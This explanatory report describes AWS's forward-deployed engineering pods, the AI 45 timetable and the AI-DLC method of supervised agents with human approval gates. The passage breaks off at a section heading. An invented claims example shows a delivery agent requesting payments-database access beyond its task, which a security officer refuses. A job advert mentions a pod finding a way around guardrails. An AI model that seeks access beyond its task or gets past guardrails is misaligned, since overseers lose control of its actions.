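# How AWS's forward-deployed engineering teams pair engineers with supervised AI agents

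## What is AWS's forward-deployed engineering unit, and why was it set up?

AWS Forward Deployed Engineering is a business unit of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. It sends small teams of engineers to work inside customers' organisations, where they build software around AI agents and connect it to the customers' data and procedures. Francessca Vasquez, AWS's vice-president of Frontier AI Engineering and Services, announced the unit in a post on Amazon's corporate website on 30 June 2026, during an AWS conference in Washington. She put the investment at $1 billion.

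Vasquez described the unit as "agentic-first", which means that AI agents take part in every phase of the work while engineers guide and check them. Vasquez also said that the unit shortens deployments from months to days and leaves customers able to run the finished system and build others after the engineers leave. These are AWS's claims about its own service, and Vasquez gave no before-and-after deployment times to support the one about speed.

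An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools, for instance by editing code or querying a database. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text to the person who asked, an agent can change a record, send a message or start another program. AWS's teams use agents, which this report calls delivery agents, to build a customer's system. That system includes other agents, called customer agents here, which keep running after the team leaves.

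A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is employed by a supplier but works inside a customer's organisation, writing production software. Palantir, the American data-software company, originated the role well over a decade ago, as Quartz noted in its report on AWS's launch. According to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026), Palantir's engineers had to understand the customer's business as well as the technology, and AWS's unit may or may not meet that standard.

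AWS calls each team of five or six engineers a pod, and each pod works with one customer in cycles of about 45 days. It is unclear how many pods AWS can field. Amazon wrote of "thousands" of engineers in its summary of the Washington conference, while Constellation Research reported that the effort would start with hundreds. AWS told Quartz that it would hire some of the engineers externally and transfer others from within the company, so it may plan to start with hundreds and grow to thousands.

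### The gap between a pilot and production

AWS justifies the unit by arguing that it is hard to move a system from a pilot, which is a limited trial, to production, where it does real work for real users.

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to settle simple claims. In a pilot, a few developers can give it a folder of old claims and check its decisions by hand. In production, the agent must pull live records from several databases, which may identify the same customer in different ways. It needs permission to open some files but not others, and it must follow the insurer's rules about who may approve a payment. If a customer complains about a refused claim, somebody must be able to work out why the agent refused it.

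Brian Mitchell, a director of product and solutions at AWS, called this the "last mile" at the launch. In remarks quoted by Constellation Research, Mitchell attributed the difficulty to integration, governance and day-to-day operation, not the language model. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave more detail on the company's earnings call of 30 July 2026, according to a transcript published by VectorShift. Jassy said an agent in production needs a secure place to run, memory, an identity that lets it act on a user's behalf, connections to tools and data, and a way to monitor what it does under real traffic. Joining these parts reliably is hard and has stalled many deployments.

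At that point, Jassy was recommending a set of ready-made components that AWS sells for the purpose. The new unit suggests that components alone have not been enough for many customers. Peter Bryant, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in Computer Weekly's *Inside AWS’s $1bn forward-deployed engineering initiative* that suppliers are investing in FDEs because their existing way of selling has not done enough to help customers get clear value.

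Vasquez attributes failed pilots to companies running them without tying them to a real business workflow. Speaking to Channel Dive, a trade publication for technology resellers, Vasquez argued that data strategy, security and governance have to be part of the design from the start, because showing that an agent can automate one task is much easier than building a system that a regulated business can operate. Dotson (2026), in *AWS launches forward-deployed engineering team to speed enterprise agentic AI adoption*, quoted Vasquez as saying that the aim is to take on a workflow from end to end, whereas earlier projects dealt with single uses. The intended customers are organisations that have finished experimenting, particularly in government, financial services and other regulated industries.

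### The 95% figure

Channel Dive followed Vasquez's explanation with a statistic often cited in writing about business AI, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots produced no measurable business impact. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents.

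Between January and June 2025 the authors interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They separated general chatbots such as ChatGPT from tools built for a particular task. They found that 60% of organisations had investigated a task-specific tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. Success meant that users or executives had reported a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The authors described the remaining 95% as a failure rate.

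The report's figures do not support that description. As Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, pointed out, four-fifths of the organisations had never piloted such a tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. Of the fifth that had, a quarter succeeded, which makes the failure rate among them 75%.

Even the 75% figure is uncertain. Wiblin inferred that the 5% came from the 52 interviews alone, which would make it two or three companies, so one or two different answers would have changed it considerably. The threshold for success was also high, so a project that broke even, or was on course to pay off a year later, counted as a failure. BigDATAwire likewise objected that Challapally and colleagues had barely explained how they calculated the headline number. They called the figures "directionally accurate" and conceded that six months might be too short to judge a complex system.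 Their appendix also defined success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators.

Wiblin also raised a conflict of interest. The authors were developing or selling agent technology, and their report recommended agent technology as the solution. The projects ran on 2024 language models, which were much weaker than those available when AWS launched its unit.

Other surveys also found that a large share of AI pilots failed to reach production. The consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% never did, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies abandoned 42% of their generative AI pilots (Fortune, 2025). The surveys counted different things, so their figures can't be averaged into a true rate.

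*The GenAI Divide* also has a less famous finding that is more relevant to AWS: projects that companies carried out with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools they built alone. That favours bringing in a supplier's engineers, although the paper cautions that companies that choose partners may differ in other ways from those that do not. The paper's diagnosis fits AWS's less well. It identifies the core barrier as tools that fail to retain feedback or adapt to their setting, rather than talent, and its respondents rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common obstacle. A resident engineering team can help with a tool that fits badly, but it is less clear whether it can do much about reluctant staff.

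### From a machine learning lab to an engineering unit

AWS had been lending experts to its customers for more than eight years before the announcement. In November 2017 it introduced the Amazon ML Solutions Lab, which offered workshops, brainstorming and guidance in building products with machine learning, or training software on data (AWS, 2017). Its first customers were Johnson & Johnson, the Washington Post and the World Bank Group. Taimur Rashid, managing director of the group that succeeded the lab, told Computer Weekly that the lab placed scientists with customers to learn the business, make prototypes and build working systems. He said companies at the time wanted machine learning for tasks such as product recommendation and fraud detection.

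OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed what customers asked for. According to Kell (2025), a surge of interest led Amazon to commit $100 million to a new group, the Generative AI Innovation Center, which AWS launched in June 2023. Rashid called this a rebranding of the lab and said that business strategists joined the scientists because generative AI affected so many parts of a company at once.

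The centre built a great many prototypes. Rashid said customers then came back for help putting them into production and training their own people. In 2025, AWS committed more money, this time for work on agents. Rashid put the sum at $120 million, but AWS (2025) and SiliconANGLE's *AWS expands its Generative AI Innovation Center with $100M investment* (2025) both gave it as $100 million when the company announced the expansion that July. The $1 billion committed in 2026 is about four and a half or five times the two earlier commitments combined, depending on which figure is used.

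According to Rashid, the latest change came about because the bottleneck has moved. Scientists can establish that a model can do a task, and strategists can work out which tasks are worth the effort. Companies now get stuck when they try to build agents into existing workflows, and for that, Rashid said, "you also need an engineer".

The unit was less of a break with the past than this suggests. Kell listed engineers among the centre's staff, alongside scientists and strategists, and Vasquez's announcement credited the centre's engineers with work on thousands of customer projects. The difference seems to be which engineers AWS now sends. In CRN's *AWS AI Director On Forward Deployed Engineers*, Rashid described them as the people who built AWS's own production services, now working with the centre's scientists.

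AWS merged the Innovation Center into the new unit. Vasquez told CNBC, as Quartz reported, that the company had never before brought everyone into one business unit with a common method of deployment. AWS kept its engineers in-house, while OpenAI and Anthropic set up separate companies with outside investors for similar work.

### What the $1 billion pays for

According to Constellation Research, the sum covers the growth of the engineering teams, market development funds, investments in cash and credits, and allocations to partner firms. Market development funds are money that a supplier gives its partners to find and win customers. Customers can spend credits on AWS's services, and a dollar of credit costs AWS only what it costs to provide a dollar's worth of computing. Vasquez told Channel Dive that part of the total would go toward training partners in AWS's methods. Quartz reported that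 all of the money comes from Amazon's own balance sheet.

Amazon has not published a breakdown of the $1 billion, so the share that will pay for engineers is unknown. Nor did it give a period for the spending, either in the announcement or in its results a month later, so the sum could be one year's budget or five. Amazon did give an end date for a separate $1 billion programme unveiled at the same conference, which offers credits until October 2030 to American intelligence agencies that move their systems to AWS. The sum for the engineering unit is small for AWS in any case. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's sales in the third quarter were running at $184 billion a year, which makes $1 billion about two days' revenue.

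Amazon has told investors little about the unit. Amazon (2026) listed it once among many highlights in the second-quarter results of 30 July, repeating the $1 billion figure, the names of six early customers and the promise of deployment "in days rather than months". Neither Jassy nor Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, mentioned the unit on that day's earnings call.

Their remarks on the call do show what AWS stands to gain. Jassy described demand for AI as heavy at two extremes. At one, AI laboratories and a few very popular applications use enormous amounts of computing. At the other, companies save money by automating jobs such as customer service. The systems that companies already run in production fall between the two. Most of them make little use of AI, and Jassy expects them to become the largest source of demand. Olsavsky added that customers who spend more on AI also use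 more of AWS's ordinary services. Once an agent is in production in a customer's AWS account, the customer will keep paying Amazon for the computing it uses long after the engineers have left, which gives AWS a reason to fund the unit even if the engagements earn very little.

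## Who is in a team, and how do its 45 days run?

AWS pairs each of the five or six engineers in a pod with AI agents, according to Channel Dive. But Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon’s AWS commits $1 billion toward new unit for embedded AI engineers*, reported that AWS aimed to send customers "five to six pods of engineers", which could mean about 30 people per customer. This is probably a mistake, because Channel Dive and CIO Dive also interviewed Vasquez, and both reported five to six engineers per pod.

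Amazon says many of the engineers build AWS's own AI services. They should know where those services tend to fail, and they can report faults to the colleagues who maintain them. Engineers AWS hires from outside the company will start without that background.

Rashid told Computer Weekly that the teams also include scientists, strategists and security specialists. It is unclear whether these people count towards the five or six. If they do, a pod has fewer software engineers than its size suggests.

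The security staff, at least, seem to come from a separate group. AWS advertised for a manager to lead the unit's security engineers and decide how to assign them to pods, where they review systems and hand the security work over to the customer. AWS wrote of security's place in the unit that "without it, nothing goes to production". In the advert's imagined working day, the manager first meets security engineers from three engagements. One pod has found a way around a system's guardrails, the limits on what an AI may do, and a new financial customer needs reviewers that week. Later the manager reassures a customer's head of security, who wants to know that data will stay isolated before letting the system go live.

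### The engineers' jobs

Job boards republished several of the adverts that AWS placed for the unit in the summer of 2026. They cover a range of ranks.

| Post | Responsibility | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Deployed Engineer II | One strand of a customer's project, from requirements to production | 30–50% |
| Forward Deployed Engineer | Technical direction of projects with several strands | 30–50% |
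| Principal Forward Deployed Engineer | Standards and reusable designs for several customers | Up to 25% |
| Forward Deployed Engineering Manager | 5 to 15 engineers, in one pod or more | Up to 25% |
| Senior Forward Deployed Engineering Manager | 15 to 30 or more engineers, in several pods | 30–50% |

AWS's advert for a Forward Deployed Engineer II has the most detailed account of daily work. The engineer learns how the customer's business runs, turns its requirements into a design, then writes, tests and deploys the code. Typical work includes building software that finds relevant company records and passes them to a language model, and connecting the model to the customer's existing applications. The engineer also reviews colleagues' code, sets up monitoring and traces the cause when a live system fails.

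Engineers at this rank work on business problems that someone else has already defined. AWS expects the more senior Forward Deployed Engineer to take on projects where neither the problem nor the technical approach is clear, and to coach junior colleagues. It wants principal engineers to keep writing and reviewing code while producing designs that other pods can copy. Every pod therefore has some access to work done for earlier customers, which could help AWS shorten later projects.

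None of these adverts lists directing delivery agents as a duty, although Vasquez describes it as central to the unit's method. AWS may assume experienced engineers already have the skill. The adverts also don't show how much of an engineer's day goes into checking agents' work.

The travel figures also suggest that engineers may not always work on a customer's site full-time. Forty-five calendar days contain about 32 working days, so an engineer who travelled for 30 to 50% of them would spend roughly 10 to 16 days with a distant customer and work remotely for the rest. An engineer who lived nearby could be there every day without travelling, and the percentages may be averages across busy and quiet periods.

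Some pods will work on classified government systems. AWS required applicants for the Engineer II, principal and manager posts to have American citizenship and an active top-secret clearance with a polygraph test. This fits Vasquez's emphasis on government customers, and it limits who can join those pods.

A pod may share its manager with others. AWS sought a junior manager to lead 5 to 15 people and a senior manager to lead 15 to 30. At 5.5 engineers per pod, the junior manager would have one to three pods and the senior manager about three to five. Amazon asked for at least ten years of software development and five of managing engineering organisations in its advert for a senior post in London, *Senior Forward Deployed Engineering Manager, AWS Forward Deployed Engineering* (2026). The senior manager decides who joins each pod, sets the pace of its work and defines the tests a system must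 pass before it goes into production, which Amazon specified was "not a consulting engagement manager role".

### The "AI 45" schedule

AWS calls its timetable AI 45. According to Constellation Research, the customer and AWS take 45 minutes to reach an idea, 45 hours to make a prototype and 45 days to complete an engagement, though these times vary by case.

Marketing Edge gave a different purpose for the 45 hours in its report on an August 2026 media briefing by Jonathan Allen, an AWS executive in residence. In that version, the hours are for finding out whether the customer has the data, infrastructure and security controls to make the idea work, and whether it makes economic sense. The 45-day push to production starts only afterwards. Both versions can be true if building the prototype is how these things are checked. For instance, an insurer that tried a rough claims agent on real records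 would soon discover if two of its databases identified the same customer differently.

It is also unclear whether AWS counts only working time. Forty-five working hours is slightly more than an ordinary work week, while 45 consecutive hours is less than two days. Forty-five working days is nine weeks, while 45 calendar days is about six and a half weeks.

The Innovation Center, which AWS merged into the unit, spent longer on the first step. Sri Elaprolu, its director, told Kell in December 2025 that each project began with a workshop lasting several hours. The workshop brought together the customer's business leaders, its technologists and the people who look after its data, some of whom had never met to discuss the idea. Elaprolu said the business side often wanted something the technology was not ready for, or the technologists wanted an experiment the business did not care about. Once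 they agreed, the team checked the data's quality and availability and settled what return to expect and by when.

Elaprolu then described a phase for preparing employees to use the new system, because a system in production earns nothing if few people adopt it. Neither account of AI 45 has a separate step for this. The gap is notable if *The GenAI Divide*, a paper by MIT researchers, is right that reluctance to adopt new tools is the most common obstacle.

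### How "days" relates to 45 days

AWS's standard engagement lasts about a month and a half, so its promise to cut deployments "from months to days" does not mean that a customer gets a working system within a few days. Only the 45-hour step of AI 45 takes a few days, and it ends with a prototype or a decision to go ahead.

AWS has since given a longer range. Julia Chen, the AWS vice-president responsible for its partner programme, said the company expected its own and its partners' engagements to reach production in 45 to 90 days (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production*, 29 November). AWS was also more modest when recruiting. It told prospective security managers that the unit worked in "weeks, not quarters", and it asked engineers to cut the time before customers see value "from months to weeks".

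The 45-day count can also leave out earlier work. Joshua Bushman, a senior director at World Wide Technology, a large AWS partner, told Haranas that the 45-to-90-day range was possible because customers would already have made some big decisions, such as where the system would run and which language model to use. In Allen's version of AI 45, the feasibility check also comes before the 45 days.

The 45-day target is older than the unit. Kell reported that the Innovation Center could take six to eight weeks to put a project into production when it opened in 2023, and as little as 45 days by December 2025. The unit's standard engagement therefore falls within its predecessor's original range of 42 to 56 days. AWS may have made a real gain by doing more in the same time, which is different from cutting the time from months to days. Vasquez says that pods take on whole workflows, whereas earlier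 projects dealt with single uses.

### From observer to operator

The customer's engineers are supposed to take over during those weeks. Amazon describes them as moving from observers to co-builders to "autonomous operators". In the insurer's case, they might begin by watching the pod connect the claims databases, then write some of the agent's payment rules with the pod, and finally change those rules and handle a failure on their own.

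Rashid told Computer Weekly that the pod is responsible for the result and teaches the customer's staff while producing it. Much of the teaching covers AI-DLC, AWS's method for building software with agents. According to CIO Dive, the customer's engineers help create workflows that they can keep using after the pod leaves, supported by agents that remain in place.

Amazon's announcement gives no timetable for the three stages and no test for moving from one to the next. The last stage is likely to be the hardest to fit in. A team learns to operate a system partly by handling its failures, and a system that goes live near the end of an engagement may not have had many. The customer also has to release engineers from other work for long enough to learn. If the pod falls behind, its members will be able to write the code faster than they can teach someone else to do it.

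According to Quartz, Vasquez said the key measure of the programme is how quickly clients build something new or expand their technical abilities. To measure that, AWS would have to track customers after its engineers left.

AWS also plans for the pods to stay. Constellation Research reported that customers would have an exit strategy, but that the engineers were likely to remain involved and take on further uses. In its job adverts, AWS asks even the Engineer II to look for chances to expand the customer's use of AI. A customer that can run its first system alone may still want help with a second, so a pod's departure date is a poor guide to whether the customer has become self-sufficient.

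### Two variations

Rashid told Computer Weekly that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had created a technology hub in Seattle, where a dedicated team from AWS's Innovation Center supports the bank's staff. Rashid described the hub as "a neutral space" for both teams. The bank picks possible uses for AI and sends suitable groups of employees, who spend three weeks building and reviewing a system before going home to put it into production.

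Rashid said this had gone on for more than a year and led to production systems in business lending, risk management and core IT. This account of the results comes from AWS rather than the bank. The three weeks can't be compared with the 45 days, because the bank's employees finish the job in Australia. The arrangement has them building from the start and takes them away from their daily duties, which may make it easier to learn. But the AWS team is far from the bank's offices and the people who will use the system.

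A second variation concerns physical AI, which runs machines such as robots. In an interview covered by Stevens (2026) in *Forward-deployed engineering scales physical AI*, Alla Simoneau, who leads the unit's physical AI work, described the team as "an extended bench" for a customer's own scientists and engineers. The two groups first agree on a problem and then work side by side in the customer's lab for about 45 days.

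Physical AI adds hardware to the usual difficulties with data and models. Simoneau said that small models on the device make the decisions that cannot wait, while unusual cases go to the cloud, where engineers use them to retrain the model. She described the aim of the 45 days as a solution that "can move into the real world". That could mean a machine that is ready to leave the lab, which is an earlier stage than a system doing real work for users. She gave the interview at AWS's own conference in December 2026, where the broadcaster was a paid media partner.

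### Hundreds or thousands of engineers

It is unclear whether AWS has hundreds or thousands of engineers for this work. Amazon's figure and Constellation Research's could both be right if the unit started small and then grew, but *AWS is spending $1bn to put its engineers inside customers’ offices* (The Next Web, 2026) describes it as already starting with "thousands". According to Marketing Edge, Microsoft gave a firmer figure of 6,000 engineers for a similar programme in July 2026.

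A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not an AWS forecast, shows why the difference matters. If each pod has 5.5 engineers, completes about eight 45-day engagements a year and is never idle, 300 engineers could run about 440 engagements a year and 1,000 could run about 1,475. At 90 days per engagement, both totals would halve. Holidays, training, pods that stay on for more work, and gaps between customers would reduce them further.

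Kell reported that the Innovation Center had worked with well over 1,000 customers in two and a half years, or more than 400 a year. Even in this idealised case, with one engagement per customer, the new unit would serve about as many customers a year as its predecessor did if it had 300 engineers. With 1,000 engineers, it could serve more than three times as many.

Demand probably exceeds either figure. In *AWS’ $1B FDE Push*, Haranas (2026) reported in October that Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's partner business, said there was "absolutely more demand than supply" for this kind of help. AWS is training partner firms to supply more engineers, some of whom will join mixed pods. AWS repeatedly mentions "strategic enterprise customers" in its adverts, so smaller companies may find it harder to get a pod while engineers are scarce.

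## How is the work divided between agents and engineers?

Amazon says the unit builds software using the AI-Driven Development Life Cycle (AI-DLC). Agents plan and carry out the work, while people answer the agents' questions, approve their plans and check what they produce. The method is older than the unit. Swami Sivasubramanian, AWS's vice-president for agentic AI, introduced it at an event in Bengaluru on 1 August 2025, according to Baruah (2025), in *AWS Launches New AI Methodology to Transform Software Development*.

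AWS presented AI-DLC as an alternative to two ways of programming with AI. In AI-assisted development, people do most of the work and use AI for specific tasks, such as completing code. In AI-autonomous development, AI is supposed to build a whole application from a description without anyone stepping in. AWS's *AI-Driven Development Life Cycle*, the post that introduced the method, says both have disappointed in speed and quality, though it gives no measurements.

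### The AI-DLC loop

AI-DLC repeats one short cycle for every activity in a project, from gathering requirements to fixing a live system. AWS's *Open-Sourcing Adaptive Workflows for AI-Driven Development Life Cycle (AI-DLC)*, published in November 2025, gives it seven steps:

1. People set the agent a task.
2. The agent drafts a plan and asks about anything unclear.
3. People answer the questions.
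4. The agent refines the plan.
5. People approve it.
6. The agent carries it out.
7. People verify the result.

The cycle has two approval gates, where an agent must stop until a person approves its work. The person reviews the plan before the agent carries it out and the output afterwards. The early gate exists because a wrong assumption is much easier to correct in a plan than in thousands of lines of code, according to *AI-Driven Development Lifecycle* by buildwithdc, who leads AWS's AI-DLC programme in South-East Asia.

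The questions matter because language models tend to fill gaps in their instructions with guesses. AWS's *Building with AI-DLC using Amazon Q Developer* shows how the method deals with this in a small puzzle game project. AWS instructs the agent in written rules to ask instead of assuming. The agent puts multiple-choice questions in a file, always with an "Other" option, and people type their answers there. The agent then checks for missing or contradictory answers and asks again if it finds any.

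The agent also proposes how much of the process a project needs. A simple bug fix can go almost straight to coding, while a complicated feature needs design work first. For the puzzle game, the agent recommended skipping every optional stage, and the developers agreed, though they could have restored any of those stages. Some stages always run, including requirements analysis and the final build and test.

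### Inception, Construction and Operations

A project starts with an intent, a short statement of what the organisation wants to achieve. During the Inception phase, the agent divides the intent into units of work. Workshop Studio's *AI-DLC Core Framework*, a copy of AWS training material, defines a unit as a self-contained piece of work that delivers measurable value. Business staff and developers then sit together to review the units in a session called Mob Elaboration, answering the agent's questions and correcting its proposals on the spot. In an example from Workshop Studio's *Inception Phase*, a team building a game notices that one unit has no performance requirements and adds one for frame rate.

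Construction turns the units into tested software. The agent models the business rules, designs the architecture, and then writes code. The team gathers again for Mob Construction, where it settles technical questions as the agent raises them. This work proceeds in bolts, cycles of a few hours or days in which the agent builds a unit or part of one. Bolts replace the sprints of ordinary software development, which usually last weeks. AWS also calls a pod's whole 45-day engagement a sprint, and a sprint of that length could contain many bolts.

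Operations covers releasing the system and keeping it running. The agent checks logs and performance measurements for signs of trouble and proposes fixes, which it carries out if developers approve.

| Phase | What the agents produce | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Questions, requirements, units of work, a list of risks | What the system is for, what it must do and how to measure success |
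| Construction | Designs, code, tests, software packaged for release | Which technical trade-offs to accept and whether each output is good enough |
| Operations | Deployment scripts, warnings, proposed repairs | Whether to release the system and whether to make each repair |

AWS described the Operations phase before its software fully included it. A software engineer in the Australian Public Service tried the published rules on one small feature and reported in *AWS AI-DLC in the APS* that, as of April 2026, they contained only a placeholder for that phase. AWS has since filled it in. Its *AI-DLC Workflows 2.4 · Blueprint v3* lists seven stages for operating a system, and the whole method has grown to five phases and 32 stages. Amazon has not said which version the pods use.

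### An invented example: sorting insurance claims

The following project is invented to show the method at work and does not describe an AWS customer.

An insurer wants AI agents to sort home-insurance claims. Its staff currently read each claim and send it to one of three queues: quick payment, a claims adjuster, or a specialist team for injuries. Some claims come from a web form and others from notes that call handlers type. The pod meets the claims manager, several handlers, the insurer's engineers and a security officer. They agree that the intent is to get each claim into the right queue within ten minutes.

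A delivery agent reads the insurer's existing claims software, because the new system has to connect to it. It then asks:

- May the new agents reject a claim, or only sort it?
- If a claim fits two queues, should the agents choose one or ask a person?
- How long must the system keep the reason for each decision?

The manager answers that the agents may only sort claims, that they should ask a person when in doubt, and that the system should keep a record of its reasons for seven years. But the manager has also written that no employee should handle a claim before it reaches its queue. The delivery agent points out that this conflicts with the instruction to ask a person, and the manager makes an exception for doubtful claims.

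The agent's draft plan sends every claim under £1,000 to quick payment. The manager corrects this. The amount on a new claim is only the customer's guess, and a leak reported as £300 of damage may have ruined a floor, so leaks should go to an adjuster whatever the amount. The handlers all know this rule, but nobody had written it down, and the agent could not have found it in the insurer's files. The agent revises the plan and the team approves it, with three units of work:

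- Intake turns web forms and phone notes into records with the same fields.
- Sorting chooses a queue and stores the reason.
- Hand-off places the claim in the queue and lets staff move it.

When construction begins, the pod gives each unit to a different delivery agent. The three agents can work at the same time because the team has already agreed on the format of the records that pass between the units. One agent proposes giving the sorting system access to the payments database, which would make it easier to look up a customer's past claims. The security officer refuses because sorting a claim does not require bank details.

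After a two-day bolt, the sorting unit is ready for a test on 500 past claims whose correct queues the insurer knows. It fails, sending 14 of the 40 injury claims to ordinary adjusters. The delivery agent traces the mistakes to the abbreviation "BI" in the phone notes. Call handlers use it for "bodily injury", but the sorting system treats it as "buildings insurance". The agent changes the instructions so that "BI" always means bodily injury and repeats the test. This time all the claims go to the right queues.

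An engineer reviews the change and asks the handlers about it. They explain that "BI" means buildings insurance on the web form. The repair would have sent ordinary web claims containing "BI" to the injury team, but it passed the test because none of the test's web claims contained the abbreviation. The engineer tells the agent to interpret "BI" according to where the claim came from, and adds web claims that contain it to the test. The agent could repair the fault that the test exposed, but it took someone who knew the business to see that the test was incomplete.

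For the final check, the new system sorts copies of live claims for a week while staff sort the originals. The two disagree on 90 of 2,000 claims. Senior handlers examine the 90 and find that the staff were wrong about 50 and the system about 40, none of which involved an injury. The manager approves the release.

A month later, a storm triples the number of claims and the system starts missing its ten-minute target. A delivery agent that monitors the system proposes adding computing capacity, and an engineer approves.

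### Delivery agents and customer agents

In the example, a person approves the extra capacity but not each claim that the finished system sorts. AI-DLC's approval gates control delivery agents, not customer agents. A customer agent waits for a person only if the pod and the customer design it that way, as the insurer did for doubtful claims. A customer can therefore infer little from a promise of human oversight during development about how much oversight the finished system will have.

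That matters more as customer agents take on more of a business's work. At the launch, Brian Mitchell of AWS said companies are moving towards networks of agents that "plan, decide, and execute across workflows", Constellation Research reported. A mistake by one agent in such a network could affect the work of several others before anyone notices. CIO Dive expects agents to stay after a pod leaves, and these may include delivery agents too.

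AWS has said little about which delivery agents the pods use. Amazon's announcement mentions "purpose-built agents" and "agentic deployment technology" but names no product for either. Pinapala refers to a "reusable delivery harness" in *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners*. In software, a harness is the program around a language model that supplies its tools and instructions and controls what it does. Amazon sells agents that might suit the work, such as Kiro, a coding tool, and the AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in live systems. It has not identified either as one of the pods' purpose-built agents.

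The strongest candidate for the supervised agents is the Professional Services Delivery Agent, which AWS built for its consulting arm, Professional Services. AWS introduced it in November 2025 in *Accelerate enterprise solutions with agentic AI-powered consulting*. Consultants can give it documents, diagrams or meeting notes, and AWS says it produces a detailed design and plan within hours. It then writes code, runs tests and prepares the software for release. According to AWS's *Built from the inside out*, a supervising agent assigns the work to more specialised agents, and Professional Services uses the whole system to carry out AI-DLC.

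This agent is connected to the pods in two ways. Vasquez, who leads the new unit, announced the agent and wrote about it again less than three weeks before the unit's launch. AWS also said this agent helped build a fantasy-football agent for the National Football League (NFL), and Amazon later listed a product called NFL Fantasy AI among the new unit's work. The pods may have inherited this agent along with that project. But Vasquez did not name it when announcing the unit, so its features only suggest what the pods might use.

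### How Amazon's frontier teams work

Amazon calls the pods "frontier teams", its term for small engineering teams that have reorganised their work around AI agents, and credits such teams with large productivity gains. Sivasubramanian described their habits in AWS's *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development* (June 2026). In the talk *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (2026), Liguori, an AWS senior principal engineer, explained how these habits support one another.

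Developers usually learn a team's conventions through conversations and code reviews that an agent has no access to, so frontier teams write this knowledge down in steering files. These files contain standing instructions on matters such as coding standards and how to run tests. When an agent makes a mistake, Liguori recommends asking what information it lacked and adding that to the files. Teams also need to prune the files, because many of the warnings written for older models are unnecessary for newer ones. In the claims example, the rule about leaks and the two meanings of "BI" would both belong in a steering file.

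This preparation takes time that a pod may not have. AWS tells teams to expect the first two weeks, nearly a third of a 45-day engagement, to feel slower. Liguori described taking two months, longer than an entire engagement, to prepare a codebase and establish new habits. AWS says its Professional Services consultants shorten this period by bringing steering files and experience from earlier projects. Pods could do the same for general engineering knowledge, but each customer's staff would still have to supply its unwritten rules.

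The teams also agree on what the finished work should do before an agent writes any code. An agent can draft the specification, but engineers have to settle its ambiguities. This preparation can be a large job. Before a ten-day trial at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, a senior engineer spent three weeks dividing the project into small tasks with detailed requirements.

Engineers don't have to watch an agent work if they give it a clear task. In a chat with a coding assistant, the engineer waits up to a minute for each response, reads it and writes another instruction, which leaves little attention for anything else. Frontier teams instead keep a list of well-defined tasks, give them to several agents at once and review the results later. Kiro's *Frontier engineering teams don’t just adopt AI tools* says that some teams leave agents running overnight and check the code in the morning.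 Some report writing only 1–2% of their code by hand.

An agent can work alone for hours only if it can find its own mistakes. Frontier teams therefore let agents run the tests and correct the code until it passes. Many tests used to need a connection to live services, which made them slow. Teams can replace those services with mocks, stand-ins that always return the same responses, so an agent can run the tests on a laptop. Software that passes these tests may still fail with the real services, so teams still need to test it with them before release.

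Research outside Amazon supports the emphasis on tests. *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of 92 studies of AI agents in software development, concluded that companies adopt agents mainly where they can check the output. Agents were most common in testing, deployment and maintenance, where tests or measurements show whether something works. No such test can establish whether a requirement like the insurer's rule about leaks is right, so AI-DLC has good reason to involve so many people during Inception.

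### Approving each step or reviewing later

Some of these habits conflict with AI-DLC as AWS first described it. The original loop requires people to approve a plan and verify the result at every stage, which engineers can't do if agents work overnight while they sleep. In November 2025, AWS warned of "process atrophy", in which developers get used to letting AI decide everything and stop paying attention. It wanted tools to slow agents down when they got ahead of human review. Seven months later, it was advising teams to "feed agents instead of babysitting them".

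The two approaches are compatible if each stage is long. An engineer can approve a plan in the evening, let the agent carry it out overnight and verify the result in the morning, which completes one pass through the loop. But people then check larger amounts of work less often. In the claims example, the agent might have made a night's worth of changes on top of its first repair to "BI" before anyone looked at it.

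AWS Professional Services lets agents make low-stakes decisions and reserves human approval for matters that need judgement. AWS gives no rule for telling the two apart, and they can be hard to distinguish in advance. In the example, changing how a program reads one abbreviation would have sent claims to the wrong team, even though the change looks low-stakes. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026) describes a method that divides the work by phase instead. Agents work freely within each phase, and developers can inspect and change the specifications, designs and test results that carry over to the next.

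Requiring frequent approval can also lead to the inattention that AWS warned about. After 15 review gates, with three units of work still to build, the engineer in the Australian Public Service let the agent complete the rest automatically to avoid "review fatigue". The engineer also reported that the software lacked some features specified in the requirements, though the skipped reviews may not have been the cause. This was one person's first attempt with a method meant for teams, so it is weak evidence of how a pod would perform.

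Later versions of AI-DLC let agents do more work unattended. According to AWS's *The method, the mind, and the machine*, agents can build several units in parallel in separate copies of the code, and a software "referee" decides which changes to merge. AWS Labs' *AI-DLC Workflow v2.7.0* lists a feature called "Autonomous Construction". The release also ties each review to the exact version of the work the reviewer inspected, so an approval does not carry over to code an agent has since changed. Amazon has not said how much autonomy the pods give their agents. In its announcement, it says only that engineers "verify and guide", which could describe either approach.

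## How does the software make agents wait for human approval?

AWS publishes AI-DLC as open-source files in AWS Labs' *aidlc-workflows* repository, so anyone can read the rules meant to make an agent wait until a person approves its work. AWS has not said whether its pods use this public version or an internal one, so the pods' approval rules may be stricter or looser than the public ones.

A team installs AI-DLC by copying its files into a project, where a coding tool such as Kiro or Claude Code reads them. Version 1, from November 2025, consists of written instructions to the language model. Version 2, which AWS previewed in June 2026 and released in July, moves much of the control into ordinary code.

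### Version 1: written instructions

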